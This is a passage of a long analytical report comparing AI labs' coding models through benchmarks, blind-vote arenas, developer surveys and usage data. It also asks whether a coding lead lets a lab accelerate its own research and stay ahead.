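These results would give Google a lead that it never had in the labs' own figures. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was a point behind Sonnet 4.5 in the labs' figures but 6.4 points ahead in Vals AI's tests. Epoch AI's general index also puts Google first from the day Gemini 3 Pro was released. Opus 4.5 drew level within a week, and Google's lead may have been even shorter, because OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a day after Gemini 3 Pro and Vals AI lists no score for it.

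Anthropic's long lead on SWE-bench Verified also looks less clear, because gaps of one to three tasks are ties. GPT-5.3-Codex, for which OpenAI published no score, was one task behind Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was then three tasks ahead of Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 was three tasks ahead of Opus 4.7. Between November and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's largest lead over both OpenAI and Google was 3.2 points, which Opus 4.7 held for only a week before GPT-5.5 came out.

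On SWE-bench Pro, changing the harness changed which model led. The labs' own figures had GPT-5.4 ahead of Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4%. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), tested models in Terminus-2, another command-line harness. There, Opus 4.6 led by 56.7% to 50.5%, so the gap moved by 10.5 points in Anthropic's favour. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex, which was still below Opus 4.6's 56.7%. OpenAI's lead on SWE-bench Pro in March and early April 2026 therefore depended on how the labs ran the test.

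A lab's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. Vals AI measured 82.6% for GPT-5.5 in the simple harness and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex, though the Codex runs cost about half as much. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness alone shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

Changing the harness can change scores a lot without changing which model leads. Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* ran models on 50 tasks in two harnesses, one built for software repairs and one general-purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% in the first and 40% in the second, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. Claude's lead was therefore similar in both, at 26 and 28 points. But the order did change between Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's small o4-mini at low effort. o4-mini led by 54% to 50% in the repair harness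 and trailed by 6% to 34% in the general-purpose one.

### Why margins shrink near the top

Even with perfect tasks and identical harnesses, margins between systems shrink as scores approach 100%, because scores roughly follow the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses in its index. Stanford's AIMS lab fitted such a curve to the results of 134 systems on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In pairs of one success and one failure left out of the fitting, the curve gave the success a higher probability 94% of the time.

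Suppose lab A's best model solves 65% of the tasks and lab B's solves 50%. The odds that lab A's model solves a task are 65 to 35, or 1.86 to 1, and the odds for lab B's model are 1 to 1. On a logistic curve, a fixed difference in ability always gives the same ratio of odds. If both labs then improve at the same pace, the odds for lab A's model stay 1.86 times those for lab B's, but the gap in the share of tasks solved shrinks.

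| Lab B's score | Lab A's score | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 15 |
| 70% | 81% | 11 |
| 80% | 88% | 8 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

The shrinking margin makes lab B seem to be catching up with lab A, although it is exactly as far behind as before. The margin could shrink even if lab A were slowly pulling away. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so their margins shrink less smoothly than in this example.

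By September 2026, Vals AI's five highest-ranked labs all scored between 95.4% and 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a range of eight tasks, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it. A month later, on the harder FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 was 17 points ahead of Grok 4.7, although Grok 4.7's predecessor had been only 1.4 points behind Claude on SWE-bench Verified.

Saturation explains less of what happened in 2025. In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of solving a task were 37% higher than those of OpenAI's o1-preview. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were 70% higher than o3-mini's. By November, Opus 4.5's were only 20% higher than those of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Around a score of 50%, that last lead would have been 4.6 points instead of 3.0, still smaller than the earlier ones. The labs do seem to have become closer on this benchmark, although the ratio of their failure rates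 was almost the same in the first and last of these comparisons.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found that the top five coding models in early 2026 were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on a test of scientific reasoning, and took this as a sign that SWE-bench Verified was saturated. But labs can be equally good at coding and still differ in science. The five models also scored only about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and Fable 5 reached 95.0% a few months later. On the curve, a difference in ability at around 80% still produces more than half the score gap it would in the middle of the scale.

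### Which leads hold up

Some leads are too large for any of these problems to explain easily. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 12.4 points in Vals AI's harness and by more than 21 on SWE-bench Pro, where each lab used its own harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 13-point lead in February 2025 is also larger than the 10.5-point shift that CAIS found, though nobody has published a comparable rerun of that winter's models.

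A smaller lead is more convincing when several independent tests show it. If two models were equally good, the same one would lead on all of three independent tests a quarter of the time, but on all of five only one time in 16. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are not fully independent, because both use public repairs from GitHub, and a model that had memorised many of those repairs could lead on both. Claude's lead at rebuilding whole programs is better supported, because it appeared on both MirrorCode and ProgramBench, which grade what the finished program does.

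Benchmarks can agree on which model is ahead but differ on the size of its lead. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were almost level on the revised DeepSWE. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate compared Mythos Preview with the trend in earlier models' scores and estimated that it was about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, where memorisation was a concern, but only a month or two ahead on average across many other high-quality benchmarks.

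## What developers prefer, use and pay for

In mid-2026, 39% of professional developers used Anthropic's Claude Code at work and 16% used OpenAI's Codex, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). A year earlier, Claude Code's share had been about 3%. First place on the main coding benchmarks alternated between the two labs during that year, but Claude Code's share rose in every JetBrains survey.

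Developers also choose a tool because it is cheap or familiar, or because their employer pays for it, so a large market share doesn't prove that a lab has the best model. Blind votes are a purer comparison of quality because voters don't know which lab's model wrote the code.

### Turning votes into ratings

The best-known blind votes on coding come from LMArena (now called Arena), a venture-funded company that began as a university research project. In December 2024 it launched WebDev Arena, where a visitor describes a web application and two unnamed models each build it. The visitor tries both versions, then picks the better one, calls a tie or rejects both.

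LMArena feeds the votes into the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives every AI model a rating based on its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On the scale that chess players use, the expected win rate depends only on the gap between two ratings, d:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, lists scores from early 2025 of 1,363 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,205 for DeepSeek R1, the best model from another lab. The 158-point gap means Claude should win about 71% of their contests, counting a tie as half a win. A 30-point gap would mean a win rate of only 54%.

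The requests were much simpler than the tasks in SWE-bench. Half were no longer than 11 tokens, or roughly eight words. Many visitors clicked on a sample request, such as one for a copy of the code editor VS Code (4,189 times) or one for a game of chess (3,154 times). When Vichare and colleagues removed duplicates, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but the top three models kept their places and Claude's expected win rate against R1 fell by only about one percentage point.

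The first version of the arena also tested a narrow kind of programming, since every application had to fit in one file and use React, a popular toolkit for web pages. In *WebDev Arena*, Willison called the arena a benchmark of React and two related tools, TypeScript and Tailwind. Models also had to return their code in a fixed format, which suited some better than others. Without that requirement, OpenAI's o3-mini gained 16 points at high effort and an experimental Gemini model gained 89, although the Gemini result came from only 405 votes.

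Voters rejected both applications 18% of the time, often because the code didn't run. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that the site shows applications to voters even if the code has errors. Voters can therefore spot a program that obviously fails, but someone who plays a chess game for a minute is unlikely to notice that its code would be hard to maintain.

### Who led the blind votes

In late 2025, LMArena replaced WebDev Arena with Code Arena, where models build an application over several steps, as a coding agent would. TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches Code Arena for full cycle AI model evaluation* reports that its leaderboard started without the old votes, so the two sets of ratings are not comparable. The table shows the leader on four dates and the win rate that the rating gap implies.

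| Date | Leader | Best rival | Gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,363 | DeepSeek R1, 1,205 | 158 | 71% |
| 16 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 1,518 | GPT-5.2, 1,485 | 33 | 55% |
| 9 January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, 1,511 | GPT-5.2, 1,481 | 30 | 54% |
| 19 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,654 | GLM-5.2, 1,593 | 61 | 59% |

The later ratings come from LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025, 2026) and Arena (2026). Aigazine's *MiniMax M2.1 ranks 6 overall and 1 among open WebDev models* identifies the models that received the winter scores.

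Anthropic led blind votes for only part of 2025. Google took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, OpenAI with GPT-5 in August, and Google again with Gemini 3 Pro in November, before Opus 4.5 came out. The lead in these votes changed about as often as the lead on benchmarks that year.

With enough votes, a small preference can be statistically clear. In January 2026, Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by 30 points, with margins of error of 10 and 17 points respectively, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.5's win rate was only 54%, however, so voters preferred OpenAI's application almost half the time. The two models were effectively tied on SWE-bench Verified.

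Among models priced at or below Fable 5, the next-highest rated in June was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). GLM-5.2 cost $3.65 per million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), compared with $40 for Fable 5. Another blind-vote site, Design Arena, ranked GLM-5.2 above Fable 5 that month on its list for HTML pages, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026).

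Arena also ranks models on code in general, where votes barely separate old models from new ones. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the rankings, lists Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 in joint first place with 1,552 points in the week to 6 September 2026, and Fable 5 with 1,551. Fable 5 had beaten Opus 4.6 by more than 26 points on SWE-bench Pro. Perhaps visitors' requests had become too easy to show the difference, or visitors could not judge the answers. Either way, the list is a poor guide to who leads at difficult programming.

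In the week to 15 November, IT之家 reported that Anthropic still led the lists for web development and agents, while Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall list, which covers every kind of question. A week later, it reported that Fable 5.2 was seventh overall, with the same score as the nine-month-old Opus 4.6. Gemini 4 Carbon was 24 points ahead of both, which gives it an expected win rate of 53% against either.

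### The dispute over private variants

LMArena lets labs test unreleased models under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. They argued that a lab that tests many variants can publish the best score and withhold the rest, and that large labs get far more of these tests than small ones. LMArena replied that this is not unfair, because any lab can choose to submit more models.

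Luck alone can produce part of the advantage. If a lab tests 27 equally good variants, each with a margin of error of 10 points (a standard error of about five), the highest rating will on average be two standard errors, or about 10 points, above the true value. That would make an even contest look like a 51.4% win rate. An error of this size could decide the order on Arena's general code list, where one point separated the top three, but it is too small to explain Anthropic's leads of 30 to 61 points on web development.

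Votes cast after a model's release also correct an early score that was high by luck. They don't help if the variants really differ and the lab picks the one that best suits voters' taste. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which reached second place on the general chat list in April 2025. The model Meta released to the public was different and ranked far lower. LMArena tightened its rules afterwards. It has also published its rating code in *Arena-Rank*, but the code doesn't show how many variants a lab tried.

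### Having used a model and wanting to keep it

Surveys reach developers who use these models for paid work. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks developers which models they have used and which they want to use next.

Visual Studio Magazine's *Stack Overflow Dev Survey* (2025) reports that 81% of respondents had used OpenAI's GPT models and 43% had used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. But 67.5% of Claude Sonnet's users wanted to continue with it, compared with 61.2% for GPT (Stack Overflow, 2025). Among all respondents, including those who had not used the models, 51% wanted to use GPT in the next year and 33% wanted to use Claude Sonnet.

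By 2026 Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in use. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) describes the two as neck and neck, with Google a distant third. Slightly more respondents wanted to keep using Anthropic's models than OpenAI's. The 2025 survey listed model families and the 2026 survey compares companies, so the 38-point gap in 2025 overstates how far behind Anthropic was. Even so, Anthropic gained many users over the year, while its advantage in satisfaction stayed small.

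The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026), but only about 14,000 people answered the questions on attitudes to AI. The respondents weren't a random sample, because Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Stack Overflow also sells its data for training AI models, which gives it an interest in AI's success but no obvious reason to favour one lab.

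The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter funded by subscribers, found a much larger preference for Claude in 2026. In spring 2025, its readers mentioned ChatGPT 803 times and Claude 533 times in a survey with 2,997 responses (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2025). The year before, they had mentioned ChatGPT about eight times as often as Claude. By early 2026, they named Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 as their coding models more often than all other models combined, according to *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (Orosz, 2026). When asked which tools they loved, 46% mentioned Claude Code, 19% Cursor and 9% GitHub Copilot.

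Those 906 readers were mostly experienced engineers and managers in Europe and the United States who follow news about their tools. They probably adopt new tools sooner than the average developer, so Orosz's figures are better evidence of what enthusiasts prefer than of what most programmers use.

*State of AI 2026*, a survey of web developers, found that ChatGPT still had the most users, but Claude was the model developers most often paid for themselves, according to the blog post *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026). Google's Gemini was the only major model whose users had become more satisfied since the previous year.

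### Claude Code's rise in the JetBrains surveys

JetBrains makes programming tools, including its own AI assistant, and has asked developers similar questions about the AI tools they use at work several times. The table combines results from *AI Coding Agents* and JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026). The September 2025 figure for Claude Code is calculated from JetBrains' statement that use of Claude Code grew by half between then and January 2026.

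| Survey | Developers | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 24,534 | about 3% | 29% | – | – |
| September 2025 | – | about 12% | – | – | – |
| January 2026 | over 10,000 | 18% | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| May–July 2026 | over 15,000 | 39% | 21% | 12% | 16% |

JetBrains took more care than Stack Overflow to reach ordinary developers. For the January round, it ran ads that didn't mention AI on Instagram and, in China, on Zhihu, and it set quotas for each region. Only about 16% of the answers came from its own research panel. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) still warns that the company's customers may have been more likely to respond. JetBrains offers both Claude and Codex in its products, so it has little reason to prefer either.

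In January, OpenAI's position among developers was much stronger than Codex alone suggests. 28% of developers used the ordinary ChatGPT chatbot for programming at work, while 7% used Claude's.

Use of Codex at work grew roughly fivefold between January and mid-2026, partly because more developers had heard of it. Awareness rose from 27% to 65%, and among developers who knew of it, the share using it at work rose from about 11% to 25%. Claude Code was in a similar position in September 2025, when 49% of developers had heard of it and about a quarter of those used it.

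Surveys with different questions give very different shares. Stack Overflow's 66% for Claude Code in 2026 seems to refer to people who already use coding agents, whereas JetBrains counts all professional developers. IT Brew's *The most popular AI coding tools right now* describes a survey of 636 engineering professionals by Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. Jellyfish also found Claude Code at 39%, but Google's Gemini Code Assist was second at 35%. JetBrains found only 6% using Google's Antigravity, which is a separate product.

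### Tokens, budgets and revenue

Usage records show which models developers choose, without relying on what they remember or choose to report. OpenRouter sells access to models from many labs, so it can see which ones its customers use. It analysed this traffic with Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, in *State of AI* (2025). Claude models had more than 60% of programming activity on OpenRouter for most of 2025. OpenAI's share rose from about 2% in July to about 8% in November.

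OpenRouter's data covers only a small part of the market. It excludes developers who use Claude Code or Codex on a subscription and companies that buy directly from a lab. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes it easy to change models, so they are probably quicker to switch than most.

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 American decision-makers in November 2025. It estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the AI coding market among large companies and OpenAI had 21%, compared with 42% and 21% that summer. Menlo's investment is a reason for caution about the exact figures, but Anthropic also had more than half of programming use in OpenRouter's data for 2025.

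Anthropic said Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by November 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. OpenAI said more than a million developers had used Codex in the month before its desktop app came out in February. These figures can't be compared directly, and Codex's revenue is hard to isolate because ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions include Codex. One engineer told IT Brew that the Codex features in a basic OpenAI subscription were enough for their company's website.

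### Three changes of leader

GPT-5 narrowly took first place on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025 and also led the blind votes on web development. OpenAI's share on OpenRouter grew afterward, but Anthropic kept its majority. Claude Code's share in the JetBrains surveys rose from about 3% in the spring to 12% in September and 18% in January. Some of the first increase must have come before GPT-5, but the second began while GPT-5 still held the record. Developers evidently tried OpenAI's model without leaving Anthropic in large numbers.

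The change after Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 was much larger. Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies moved to Claude Code in large numbers between the end of 2025 and early 2026, often at the expense of GitHub Copilot and Cursor. JetBrains' figures show the same shift, with Claude Code gaining six points in the four months to January and another 21 by mid-2026.

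Opus 4.5 may have started this move, but benchmark leads don't explain all of it. Claude Code kept growing while OpenAI led SWE-bench Pro from December to April and Terminal-Bench from February. Codex also grew, from 3% to 16%, starting around the time GPT-5.3-Codex took the Terminal-Bench record by 12 points. That timing would fit with developers following scores. But after JetBrains had collected its January answers, OpenAI also launched the Codex desktop app and began promoting Codex inside ChatGPT, so the surveys can't show whether Codex grew because of a better model or better advertising.

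The market was also expanding. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that the share of people using AI agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. A lab whose product suited these new users could grow a lot without taking many customers from a rival.

GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September 2026, after JetBrains had finished its survey, so its effect on which models developers use at work is still unknown. Blind votes suggest the effect was limited. Anthropic had the top three models on Arena's code list in the week of Astra's release and still led the lists for web development and agents in mid-November. Although Astra led Epoch AI's general index, Lee found that it trailed Fable 5.1 on software, so its release was a weaker test of whether developers switch to the leading model than its general scores suggest.

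The best evidence that preference follows performance comes from a longer comparison. ChatGPT's advantage over Claude among The Pragmatic Engineer's readers shrank from 8:1 in 2024 to 3:2 in spring 2025, and Anthropic had led SWE-bench Verified for most of the preceding seven months. Developers seem to respond much more when a lab stays at or near the front for many months than when it holds a record for a few weeks. This pattern is tentative because there are so few changes of leader to compare.

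### Using several tools at once

Many developers use several AI tools rather than choosing one. Most of Orosz's respondents used between two and four. Stack Overflow's shares for agents were 66% for Claude Code and 59% for GitHub Copilot. These add up to 125%, so if both refer to the same group, at least a quarter of that group used both agents. An executive at the marketing company Prescient AI, who has both Claude and Codex, told IT Brew he was "almost agnostic" about some of the tools.

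This makes gains and losses harder to interpret. Between January and mid-2026, Claude Code and Codex together gained 34 points in JetBrains' surveys, while Copilot and Cursor together lost 14, so most of the growth must have come from people adding a tool or moving from something else, such as a chatbot. Still, about four in five developers who used Claude Code at work, or 31% of all developers, used it more than any other coding tool.

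A tool's market share also may not show which lab's models developers use. GitHub Copilot and Cursor both let developers choose among models from several labs, so somebody who uses Copilot may be using Claude, GPT or Gemini. One of IT Brew's interviewees valued Copilot for this choice because a simple change to a variable doesn't need an expensive reasoning model. When Claude Code replaces Copilot at a company, Anthropic may just be selling directly to developers who were already using its models.

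About one in eight of Orosz's respondents said they used whatever model was their company's default. The share may well be higher among less enthusiastic developers. A new benchmark record affects these developers only if an employer or a toolmaker changes the default, and a toolmaker may prefer a cheaper model that is nearly as good.

Large employers have the most influence over which tools developers use. In January 2026, 40% of developers at companies with more than 5,000 employees used Copilot, compared with 29% overall. Orosz found that 75% of developers at the smallest companies used Claude Code, while Copilot was ahead at the largest. He says Copilot leads there because Microsoft, GitHub's owner, is good at selling to big organisations and bundles Copilot with its other products.

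### Price and usage limits

About 15% of respondents in *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* (Orosz, 2026) mentioned cost. Companies commonly paid $100 to $200 a month per engineer for the larger Claude Code, Cursor and Codex plans, but some budgeted only about $20. British and other European companies were more likely than American ones to object to paying even $30 to $50.

Heavy users run into usage limits. About a quarter of the respondents who hit one mentioned switching to another model or tool, while others bought a larger plan or paid by the token. Several had started using Anthropic's Opus sparingly because it used up their allowance quickly. A developer can therefore consider Opus the best model and still do much of their work with another.

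Bratton reports that bills for Anthropic's customers surged later in 2026 after the company moved to usage-based pricing, and that customers were growing sceptical of high prices for AI tools. Claude Code nevertheless kept its dominant position. This is some evidence that companies valued it more than its alternatives, but it could also mean that they found it hard to leave.

Token prices are a poor guide to those bills. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol and the same as Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol on coding tasks, so a task cost about the same with either model. A task cost less than half as much with Astra as with Fable 5, for the same score. If price mattered most to developers, Astra should have won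 over many of them that autumn.

### What it costs to switch

Individual developers can change tools in minutes, and some do when they hit a usage limit. The bigger drawback is losing the habits and settings they have built up. Ananya Kapoor, an engineer at the payments company Stripe, keeps a file of instructions for Claude Code, including one to ask before changing anything. Kapoor told IT Brew that she would switch only if a new tool were substantially better or solved a problem that Claude Code didn't. A lead of one or two points on a benchmark would rarely meet that standard.

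Companies switch AI suppliers more slowly. In a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders, Menlo Ventures found that only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. The survey covered AI models in general, not only coding. Still, the result fits the way Anthropic kept its customers in the summer of 2025, since a company that waits for its supplier's next release will often have a model that scores close to the record within a few months.

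Contracts can add to the delay. Orosz's respondents described heavily subsidised company plans that tied them to one supplier, and some expected prices to rise once customers depended on the tools. Experienced managers compared this with cloud computing, where providers offered discounts for years, then charged more when customers could no longer easily leave.

JetBrains argues that developers will always move to the best individual tools, whatever else a supplier bundles with them. In its January survey, Claude Code had the highest satisfaction on the market, at 91%, but Copilot was then still the most widely used tool and did best in large companies. By mid-2026, Copilot's overall share had dropped from 29% to 21%, and Claude Code's had more than doubled. Bundling seems to have slowed the move to Claude Code without preventing it.

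By early 2026 companies had become more open to changing their programming tools. Orosz (2026), in *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools*, observed that almost every technology company seemed to be replacing them. Eighteen months earlier, the usual choice had been to buy Copilot and use ChatGPT alongside it. But a large company can take longer to review a tool than a lab keeps its lead on a benchmark. Orosz suspects that some companies had still not approved Claude Code nine months after its release, whereas the typical lead on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 lasted about a month.

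## Whether leading in coding helps a lab stay ahead

In a fundraising document that TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. The usual argument for such a lead is that AI labs write a great deal of software, so the lab with the best coding model can use it to build its next model.

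The argument holds only if a better coding model speeds up the lab's research, the speed-up is large, and rivals can't buy or copy it. If all three are true, the lab's lead would grow with each generation of AI models, as in economic models of increasing dominance.

In a reported memo quoted by Turing Post, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff to start this loop. He told them to "turn our models into primary developers" and described the final aim as AI that can improve itself. Google was behind in AI agents at the time, and Brin also told staff to close that gap. Specialists disagree about how far the loop will go. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop about automated AI research, some observers expect rapid acceleration, while others see AI as an extension of ordinary software tools.

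### From faster coding to faster research

Labs get useful work from their own models. *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (Agentic Phenomenology, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex team had GPT-5.5 study weeks of traffic and write better rules for spreading requests across its servers. The new rules made the system generate text more than 20% faster. OpenAI gained this speed from existing chips, but we can't infer from it how much sooner the company will finish its next model.

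Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). On average, they estimated that they used Claude for about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on developers' estimates of their own speed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points to another method, which uses transcripts of coding agents at work to estimate the time saved.

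Even an accurate figure for coding would overstate the effect on research. Researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for training runs and interpret results. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Suppose writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes that part five times as fast. The whole project then goes 1.32 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time at all, the project would go only 1.43 times as fast.

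The leader's advantage is even smaller because its rivals also have coding models. The table compares a leader whose model makes the affected work five times as fast with a rival whose model makes it four times as fast.

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2% |
| 80% | 2.78 | 2.50 | 11% |
| 100% | 5.00 | 4.00 | 25% |

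A better coding model therefore gives a lab little advantage in research until AI can also do most of the other work. The loop could become stronger as AI takes on that work, even if nobody can detect it now.

### Google's measurements and its chief's account

The most direct evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, which found no significant "end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, meaning the whole process of producing a better model. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by then, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind's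 new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of Google DeepMind in August, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power Google uses to develop the next Gemini models.

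Both accounts may be true. The October report assessed Argon, and Google released stronger models in the following weeks. AI could also have contributed a lot to those models without making the whole process measurably faster. But the report is better evidence of the size of the effect, at least up to October, because its finding is based on measurements. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up and has an interest in presenting his lab as ahead in a promising technique.

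If Kavukcuoglu's account were right, it would also weaken the runaway argument, because self-improvement would have helped a lab that was behind catch up. The research firm SemiAnalysis had declared in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) gave Argon about a one-in-ten chance of coming out before March 2027. It came out on 13 October 2026, although it entered Artificial Analysis's general index in ninth place. By mid-November another Gemini 4 model, Carbon, led Arena's overall list.

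### Fast progress does not mean a widening gap

Coding models are improving quickly. In November 2026, METR estimated that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

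That pace applies to the best models from any lab, so it can't show whether one lab is pulling away. Suppose the leader has a time horizon of 27 hours and a rival is two months behind, at about 18 hours. If both continue at METR's pace for a year, their horizons will be about 270 and 185 hours. The gap will have grown from 9 hours to about 85, but the rival will still be two months behind.

A lead of the same length can give a lab a larger advantage when progress is faster, even if the lab is no harder to overtake. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-month lead means a time horizon 47% longer than the rival's. Before 2024, when time horizons grew about threefold a year, the same lead would have made it only 20% longer.

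The speed-up in AI progress also came too early for coding agents to have caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024, two months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. The more likely cause is reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the three measures showing an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check this way.

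Progress doesn't seem to have accelerated again during 2026, although a strong research loop should have sped it up. Early in the year, the post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR had estimated in November. The comparison is rough because METR kept adding harder tasks. The post also forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing. If that slowdown has begun, help from AI could be offsetting it, but nobody has separated the two effects.

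Comparing the labs directly is a better way to see whether one is widening its lead. The table compares each lab's best public model at the time on Epoch AI's general index.

| Date | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Gap between first and third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 142.3 | 132.3 | 134.1 | 10.0 |
| End of 2025 | 154.2 | 153.5 | 149.9 | 4.3 |
| May 2026 | 159.4 | 156.6 | 156.2 | 3.2 |

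The best score rose by 17 points while the gap between first and third shrank by more than half. Epoch AI's later recalculation widens the gap for spring 2026 to at least 5.8 points, so the last two rows aren't proof that the labs were still converging. By either calculation, the gap was much smaller than at the end of 2024. GPT-4's year in first place also came before labs had useful coding agents.

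This index covers many subjects, and the evidence for software is more mixed. Anthropic's lead on SWE-bench Pro grew rapidly in the spring of 2026, which fits the runaway argument. But in September OpenAI went from well behind Anthropic to slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If Anthropic had been building up a research advantage for months, OpenAI should have found it harder to overcome in a single release.

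### How rivals catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how quickly other developers can match what the leaders have already achieved. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

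Other measures put the delay at more than four months. Gaining eight points would take about seven months at the index's average pace since late 2024. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, five months after Google had passed that score with Gemini 3 Pro. Even a seven-month delay would be too short to make a lead permanent.

Open publication helps explain this speed. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with o1-preview that long reasoning before an answer could raise scores sharply, but it kept most of its method secret. DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, 130 days later, which scored about four points higher than o1-preview on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek also published a description of how it had trained the model, so any other lab could learn from its work.

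Developers can also train a new model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was OpenAI's closest rival on SWE-bench Pro in the month of the accusation. Distillation from Claude can make it cheaper for a lab to approach Claude's level, though it cannot by itself take the lab past it. Nobody outside these companies knows how much the exchanges improved their models.

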